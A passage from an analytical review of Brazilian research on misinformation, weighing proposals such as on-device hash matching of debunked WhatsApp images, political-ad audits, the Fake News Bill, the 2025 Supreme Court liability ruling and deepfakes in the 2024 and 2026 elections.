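To estimate how much the system could achieve, the researchers compared the date of each fact-check with the dates when people shared the image in public groups. In the Brazilian dataset, 40.7% of the shares of 135 false images, or about 900 shares, came after a fact-checker had debunked the image. In the Indian dataset, which had 205 false images and 2,944 shares, the proportion was 82.2%. One image accounted for 1,089 of the Indian shares that came after a fact-check, and without it the proportion falls to 71.7%.

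These percentages are the most the system could have prevented for these images. It would have achieved them only if the list had reached all phones as soon as the fact-check appeared, the hash had recognised every copy, and users had obeyed every warning. It would also have done nothing about falsehoods that nobody checked.

The 2024 article repeats the proposal but overstates the evidence for it. Benevenuto and his co-authors write that fact-checkers had debunked "most of the messages" in the monitored groups before people shared them. In the 2020 study, this was true of only a minority of shares in Brazil, and that finding covers only images known to be false.

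Software that inspects messages on a phone raises privacy concerns. Reis and colleagues reply that the comparison takes place entirely on the device, so WhatsApp never sees the image and the encryption works as before. They present the design as a compromise between governments that want a backdoor into encrypted chats and a company that says moderation is impossible.

But Reis and colleagues also suggest that Facebook, which owns WhatsApp, could keep statistics on matches and on users who repeatedly send false images. This would weaken their own defence of the proposal, because if a phone reports that its owner has sent an image on the list, the company learns something about the content of a private message. The phone could still show warnings without sending reports, which would avoid this problem. They also concede that any new component on the phone gives attackers another possible way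 in.

Under the 2020 design, WhatsApp decides what goes on the list, drawing on published fact-checks or its own reviewers. The 2024 article adds the option of a network of fact-checkers. Using independent fact-checkers makes it harder for the company to impose its own views, but the app would still block or label any image whose fingerprint somebody added, and users could not tell from a row of digits what the picture was. A government could demand additions for its own purposes. The 2024 article also proposes using the system against child pornography and fake nudes of schoolchildren, which shows how readily it extends beyond fact-checking. Many people would welcome those uses, but each new one makes it more important that outsiders can inspect the list.

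The system would also miss heavily altered images. New images are the larger gap, because nearly 60% of the Brazilian shares came before the first fact-check, when the list would have contained no match. Reis and colleagues accept this and describe their proposal as only one part of a solution.

Reis and colleagues note that old images with misleading new captions are the most common kind of visual misinformation. They see this as an advantage for the system, since fact-checkers have often dealt with the picture before. But a hash of the picture does not cover a caption typed beneath it. The 1959 photo of Castro is real, and a history teacher who sent it to a class could get the same warning as someone passing it off as a picture of Rousseff. This is a good reason to prefer a warning with a link to the fact-check over a block.

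Whether warnings work is less certain. Reis and colleagues say the evidence on whether labels backfire is inconclusive, and they recommend testing different versions with users. In the 2024 article, Benevenuto and his co-authors say they think fact-checking has little or no effect on activists. If they are right, labels would help mainly in family and work chats, where people may pass on a false health tip because they think it could be useful.

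### Whether less exposure changes what people believe

Forwarding limits and blocked images are meant to reduce how much false content people see. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of reduced exposure in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, a field experiment with more than 700 WhatsApp users before the 2022 election. They randomly assigned some participants to turn off automatic downloads of images, videos and audio for three weeks, and asked them not to open such files manually. These participants could otherwise use WhatsApp normally.

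A few days after the election, the people who had turned off downloads remembered fewer false rumours. The difference was 0.38 standard deviations, which is substantial for such a simple change. They also remembered less of the true news, though that drop was much smaller. On average, they were no better at telling false rumours from true stories and no less polarised.

The average combines two opposite effects. Participants who had been receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who had rarely received any became worse. The first group is probably more like the members of the political groups that UFMG monitored, so the result is more encouraging for Benevenuto's proposals than the average is.

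The experiment tests these proposals only indirectly. A forwarding limit applies to everyone at once, but Ventura and colleagues changed only the phones of individual participants, whose friends and relatives still saw everything and could talk about it. A warning also gives people a reason to doubt an image they have seen, whereas the participants just saw less. Even so, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a few weeks of restrictions, as the newspaper article proposed, would have corrected many beliefs before the runoff.

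### Larger groups and Communities

In the 2024 article, Benevenuto and his co-authors argue that some of the restrictions WhatsApp adopted ended up being "just for the sake of appearances", because the company later introduced features that help content spread. They point to the increase in the maximum group size from 256 to 1,024 members and to Communities, a feature that links several groups.

Five groups of 1,024 members hold 5,120 people, as many as 20 groups of 256. If every group were full, the larger groups would have cancelled the whole benefit of cutting the limit from 20 chats to five. Most groups are nowhere near full, so the actual loss was smaller. It would matter most in large political groups, the subject of the newspaper article.

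WhatsApp's Communities feature lets administrators message thousands of users at once. The company announced it in April 2022 but held it back in Brazil until after that October's election, and Bolsonaro called the exception unacceptable, Euronews (2022) reported. He thought WhatsApp was following orders from the TSE, but Global Voices (2022) reported that it was not. According to PYMNTS's *Brazil Asks WhatsApp to Delay 'Communities' Launch*, federal prosecutors asked in July for a longer delay, arguing that false claims about the voting system could threaten the country's stability. WhatsApp began a gradual launch in Brazil around November.

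This delay counts against the idea that WhatsApp cared only about appearances, since the company angered the president by keeping the feature out of Brazil during the most sensitive months. The 2024 article also doesn't report any loosening of the forwarding limits, and a highly forwarded message could still go to only one chat at a time. The criticism is stronger as a description of the overall result, because WhatsApp made it harder for ordinary users to forward messages while giving organisers new ways to reach a large audience directly.

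Later experience in Mexico supports that concern. During the country's 2024 election season, propagandists used WhatsApp channels to impersonate reputable news outlets, according to Just Security. A channel post reaches all subscribers without being forwarded, so a forwarding limit can slow only its later spread.

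## Political advertising, generative AI and platform regulation

Targeted advertising is hard for outsiders to monitor, because only the people an advertiser selects are likely to see an ad. Benevenuto co-wrote two studies of political ads on Facebook, one about Russian ads in the United States and the other about the 2018 Brazilian election. Both support his argument that outsiders need to be able to audit platforms.

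### Russian ads and their audiences

In May 2018, Democrats on the US House intelligence committee published 3,517 Facebook ads linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda group. The ads ran from June 2015 to August 2017, and many concerned race, policing or immigration. The files listed each ad's cost, clicks and targeting formula (the combination of traits the advertiser had chosen). *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads* (Ribeiro, Saha and colleagues, 2018) used these files to examine how divisive the ads were and who the advertiser was trying to reach.

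These ads had a median click-through rate (clicks divided by views) of 10.8%, compared with an average of 0.9% for Facebook ads across all industries. The researchers conclude that the ads were very effective. But the 0.9% average comes from ads for businesses such as shops and gyms, and a post about a police killing may attract more clicks than an ad for running shoes, regardless of who pays for it. Clicks also don't show that anyone changed their mind.

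To measure divisiveness, the team took 485 pre-election ads that ranked near the top for cost, views, clicks or click-through rate. They surveyed 2,886 Americans, asking some whether they would report an ad to the platform, others whether they approved of it, and others whether it contained false claims. On a scale from 0 (liberals and conservatives answer alike) to 1 (they answer in opposite ways), the average gap was 0.24 for reporting, 0.34 for approval and 0.17 for false claims.

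These scores are based on very few answers per ad. Each survey aimed for about 15, including roughly six from liberals and six from conservatives. Even if 30% of each group would report an ad, the shares reporting it in two random samples of six would differ by about 0.2 on average, so chance could explain much of the gap in reporting. The paper also says that 89% of the ads contained a false claim, but this figure includes every ad that at least one respondent thought contained one.

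The researchers entered the ads' original targeting formulas into Facebook's advertising system, which estimates an audience before anyone pays for an ad. About 70% of the ads targeted audiences with a higher proportion of African Americans than the US Facebook population, and 82% targeted audiences with a higher proportion of liberals.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared these audiences with the survey answers. Liberals tended to approve more of ads whose target audience was more liberal (a correlation of 0.41), and conservatives tended to approve more of ads whose target audience was more conservative (0.32). Both groups were also less likely to report ads aimed at their own side, but these correlations were weaker (−0.17 and −0.15). The correlation for false claims was not significant. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that the ads were aimed at people who agreed with them, and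 weaker evidence that they were aimed at people who wouldn't report them.

Facebook may have made this targeting easier, because its system suggests more interests once an advertiser enters one. In about 64% of the ads, at least three of the chosen interests were ones Facebook suggested for other interests in the same formula. For one ad, all 13 interests, including Islam and Ramadan, could have come from the suggestions. The advertiser may not have used them, though, since anyone trying to reach Muslims might think of Ramadan without help.

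User complaints are a poor way to find an ad that reaches mainly people who like it, and its opponents may never learn that it exists. The researchers could study these ads only because a congressional committee had published them. They recommended that Facebook prioritize ads with very narrow audiences defined by race or politics in its manual reviews, and put the ads and audience estimates on a public website.

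### Undeclared political ads in Brazil

For the 2018 Brazilian election, the researchers collected ads themselves. During the official campaign, which began on 16 August, only candidates, parties and coalitions could pay to promote electoral content online. Each ad had to carry the words "Propaganda Eleitoral" and the tax number of the person or organisation responsible. Facebook let advertisers declare their political ads, which then appeared in its public Ad Library, but advertisers could keep ads out of the library by not declaring them.

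One concern was that Brazilian companies, which may not donate to candidates, could secretly support them by buying ads. In April 2018, Benevenuto, Ricardo Campos and Juliano Maranhão warned in Folha de S.Paulo about online slush funds. Benevenuto's team also spoke in the Senate about the risks of online manipulation.

*Facebook Ads Monitor* (Silva, Vaz de Melo and colleagues, 2020) describes a browser extension that copied the ads in volunteers' Facebook feeds, along with Facebook's explanation of why the person was seeing each one. More than 2,000 people installed it and 715 actively used it. Between March and the runoff in October, it collected 239,000 ads from 40,000 advertisers. The extension did not recognise the label on declared election ads, so it missed them. This was useful because any political ad it collected was one that the advertiser had not declared to Facebook.

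The team trained a neural network to find these ads, using 10,000 declared ads from the Ad Library and 10,000 of the volunteers' ads, which three students had labelled by hand. They chose a strict setting that caught 78% of political ads in tests and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. They then ran the network on 38,110 distinct Portuguese-language ads from the campaign period. It flagged 835, or about 2%, from 577 advertisers.

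The researchers checked 300 of the flagged ads by hand. They found 19 that were not political, including one from an ice-cream shop that presented its products as candidates, and were unsure about 2 more. At that rate, about 780 of the 835 flagged ads were political. If the software missed 22% of political ads, as it did in the tests, the true total would be closer to 1,000, or 2.6%.

The 2023 textbook chapter by Reis, Melo and colleagues, *Desinformação em Plataformas Digitais*, counts 1,133 of the same 38,110 ads (2.9%) as political at the same setting, and doesn't explain why this differs from 835. The 835 figure is safer to quote because the hand check applies to it.

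An undeclared ad was not necessarily illegal or misleading. In the hand-checked sample, 232 advertisers had posted clearly political ads. Of these, 189 were politicians or parties, 15 were news organisations and 28 were others. Some of the ads from news organisations promoted interviews or election coverage. The NGO Sou da Paz ran nine ads about reducing gun violence and crime, and a Marxist group ran two, one of which criticised Bolsonaro. Of all 835 ads, 90 included the legally required notice and tax number, although the advertisers had not declared the ads to Facebook.

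The paper reports no case of a company secretly financing a candidate. It also can't show how common undeclared ads were on Facebook as a whole, because the volunteers were not a random sample and the extension worked only in desktop browsers, so it recorded nothing people saw in the Facebook app on their phones.

The study still makes a strong case for outside audits, because nobody can find undeclared ads by searching a library of declared ones. But the audit depended on Facebook, the company being audited. When Facebook changed how it labelled ads in June 2018, the extension missed some ads for several days. A legal right to data would be more reliable than software that a company can disrupt by redesigning a page. Silva and colleagues recommend having several independent auditors, because campaigns could learn to avoid the phrases that one classifier detects.

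Facebook's parent company, Meta, had still not solved the problem by the 2022 presidential election. Reis and colleagues describe a test in which researchers got a false ad past Meta's checks. The ad claimed that the election date had changed, and the person placing it was in London and paid in foreign currency.

### Benevenuto's positions on regulation

The fullest statement of his position on regulation is a joint one, from about 2025, by Reis, Melo and colleagues, in *O Combate à Desinformação nas Plataformas Digitais*. Benevenuto is one of its four authors. They support:

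- access to platform data for monitoring and audits, including audits of how algorithms choose what to promote
- transparency in political advertising
- labels on false content
- a ban on deceptive practices such as fake profiles
- enforcement, with penalties for those who break the rules
- media education.

They want governments to write the rules with experts and civil society, and to update them as platforms change. In their 2023 chapter, they had already called regulation important but argued that technical tools were still needed.

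The two advertising studies directly support the proposals on audits and advertising, but the evidence for the other proposals is thinner. In this short overview, the four authors don't test whether penalties would make platforms remove more falsehoods, or how much lawful speech platforms might also remove. Labels also require someone to decide what is false, a problem that a public register of ads largely avoids.

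Reis and colleagues are more cautious about automatic detection. They warn that software can be biased, invade privacy or restrict free expression, and that it depends on good data and an understanding of local context. They want these systems to explain their decisions, partly so that fact-checkers can use the results.

The chapter also discloses that Benevenuto sits on TikTok's safety advisory council. This connects him to a company that new rules would affect, although a platform would be unlikely to lobby for the audits and penalties the chapter calls for.

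### The Fake News Bill

Neither this chapter nor the 2024 article *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil* mentions the Fake News Bill (Bill 2630 of 2020). Some of their proposals resemble parts of the bill, but this does not amount to an endorsement.

The Senate passed the first version of the bill in June 2020, and the Chamber of Deputies then rewrote it several times. According to IDP (2023), a Brazilian teaching and research institute, in April 2023 the government sent a proposal with 59 articles and Orlando Silva, the deputy in charge of the bill, presented one with 66. By then the bill would have required large platforms to assess the risks their services created, identify advertisers, undergo external audits and give researchers access to data. It would also have made them liable for harm caused by content they were paid to distribute.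 Coutinho and Kira (2023), in *PL das Fake News na regulação da internet*, stressed that, despite its nickname, the bill went well beyond punishing people who spread or finance misinformation.

The Chamber voted in April 2023 to fast-track the bill, but Silva asked for a postponement on 2 May, when its supporters lacked a secure majority. Google had campaigned against it, as had Bolsonaro's allies and many evangelical politicians. On 9 May, Telegram sent its users in Brazil a message opposing the bill. In April 2024 the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, set the text aside and announced a working group to draft a new one.

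In an opinion supporting the bill, IAB (2023), a Brazilian lawyers' institute, blamed the bill's failure on an alliance between technology companies and the far right that made false claims of censorship. The companies did lobby against the bill, but not every objection was false. A platform that can be penalized for leaving a post up, but not for taking it down, has a reason to remove anything doubtful. Supporters replied that the bill mostly regulated how companies managed risks and handled complaints, and that it gave users a right to appeal. That answers part of the objection, but an appeal does little for a candidate if it succeeds after election day.

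The main privacy objection was to the Senate version's requirement that messaging services keep records of who had forwarded mass messages. Supporters pointed out that the records would not include the content and the rule covered only messages that reached at least 1,000 people. But a company can't know in advance which messages will reach 1,000 people, so it would have to track the forwarding of many others too. The Chamber later dropped the requirement.

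The 2024 article complains that viral messages on WhatsApp are almost impossible to trace, but it doesn't ask the company to keep such records.

### The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling

With the bill stalled, the Supreme Court changed some of the rules. The Marco Civil da Internet, a 2014 law, generally made a platform liable for a user's post only if the platform disobeyed a court order to remove it. In June 2025 the court held that this did not sufficiently protect fundamental rights.

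Platforms can now be liable for many kinds of illegal content if they fail to act after a user notifies them. Liability for defamation and other offences against a person's honour still requires a court order. The court presumes platforms liable, even without a notice, for illegal content in paid ads or spread by bot networks, unless they can show that they acted diligently and within a reasonable time. Platforms must also prevent the mass circulation of certain very serious content, including incitement to overthrow democracy.

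The rule on ads gives Facebook a stronger reason to check who is buying them. But it concerns illegal content, so it would not apply to every undeclared ad that the Brazilian study found. The court also required platforms to publish annual reports on notices and advertising. The companies write these reports themselves, and the reports do not give researchers the independent access that Benevenuto and his co-authors want.

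The effect on WhatsApp is more limited. The court kept the old rule for private communication on messaging services, which protects ordinary chats. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a political group with a thousand members and a link that anyone can use to join.

### Generative AI and deepfakes

Benevenuto and his co-authors discussed generative AI only briefly before the 2024 municipal elections. In their 2023 chapter, Reis and colleagues warned that ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney could be used to spread misinformation, because they were easy to use and subject to few clear rules. As an example of false images already in circulation, they cited a news story about the AI-generated picture of the Pope in a puffer coat. They called for research into how people were using the tools and did not predict any effect on an election.

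The 2024 article, published two months before the municipal vote, mentions deepfakes as a form of sexual abuse. It describes people creating fake nudes of teenage students and sharing them in school groups.

After those elections, in a chapter from about 2025, Reis and colleagues repeated the general warning and added that language models such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek can produce false content that looks reliable. They also wrote that such models could help fight misinformation, and argued that detection software must handle audio, images and video as well as text. The passage contains no measurements and no forecast for 2026.

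In February 2024, Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, banned deepfakes used to help or harm a candidate, even when the person shown had agreed. Campaigns could use AI for other material if they labelled it. A candidate who broke the ban could lose their registration or, if elected, their office.

Deceptive deepfakes circulated in the 2024 campaign but did not dominate it as many people had feared. The clearest harm was to women. People circulated fake nudes of several female candidates, including two running for mayor of São Paulo. These cases were closer to the school cases in the 2024 article than to the forged speech that people usually fear will change the result of an election. Such an image can humiliate a candidate or drive her out of politics even if nobody believes it is real. The Grupo de Trabalho sobre deepfakes, a government working group, recommended adding specific protection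 against sexual deepfakes to Brazil's proposed AI law, Bill 2338 of 2023.

The evidence that political deepfakes had limited reach comes from cases that journalists and researchers found, and it is weakest for private chats. But it is consistent with the findings from 2018, because people who can mislead others with old photos, such as one of Castro, have little need to generate images with AI.

By 2026 the distinction between deepfakes and other AI content had become harder to apply. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, the election lawyers Coura, Liz and Gomes argue that the TSE's rules treat similar material inconsistently. Deepfakes typically altered an existing video, but generative AI can now produce the same result without one. It may therefore be unclear whether a realistic scene made from a written prompt needs a label or is banned. This matters because of the penalties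 that the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes described in August 2026, when he warned that candidates who used AI to misinform voters could lose their candidacy or office (O Tempo, *Candidatos que utilizarem IA para desinformação nas eleições poderão sofrer cassação*, 2026).

Deepfakes appeared in the 2026 campaign despite the threat of penalties. They were the most common use of AI in election misinformation, according to Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026). The deepfakes drew millions of views, and some falsely showed people endorsing a candidate. This supports the general warning of 2023 much more strongly than anything from the municipal elections.

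Millions of views don't show that deepfakes changed many votes. Some viewers will have recognised the fake, and others probably supported the candidate already. In *Por que impacto da IA em eleições pode estar sendo exagerado*, Braun (2026) reports on a study by the Oxford researcher Felix Simon, who concludes that AI has much less power over elections than people had assumed. Simon argues that the internet is already full of misinformation, so adding more does not necessarily have a greater effect.

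Benevenuto and his co-authors similarly caution in the later chapter that it is hard to measure how far misinformation influences votes. They suggest using opinion surveys to track something more tangible, such as whether people believe conspiracy theories or trust vaccines. For a fake endorsement, researchers could ask voters whether they think the person really supports the candidate. That would show how many people held the false belief, but to establish that the video caused it, researchers would have to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not.
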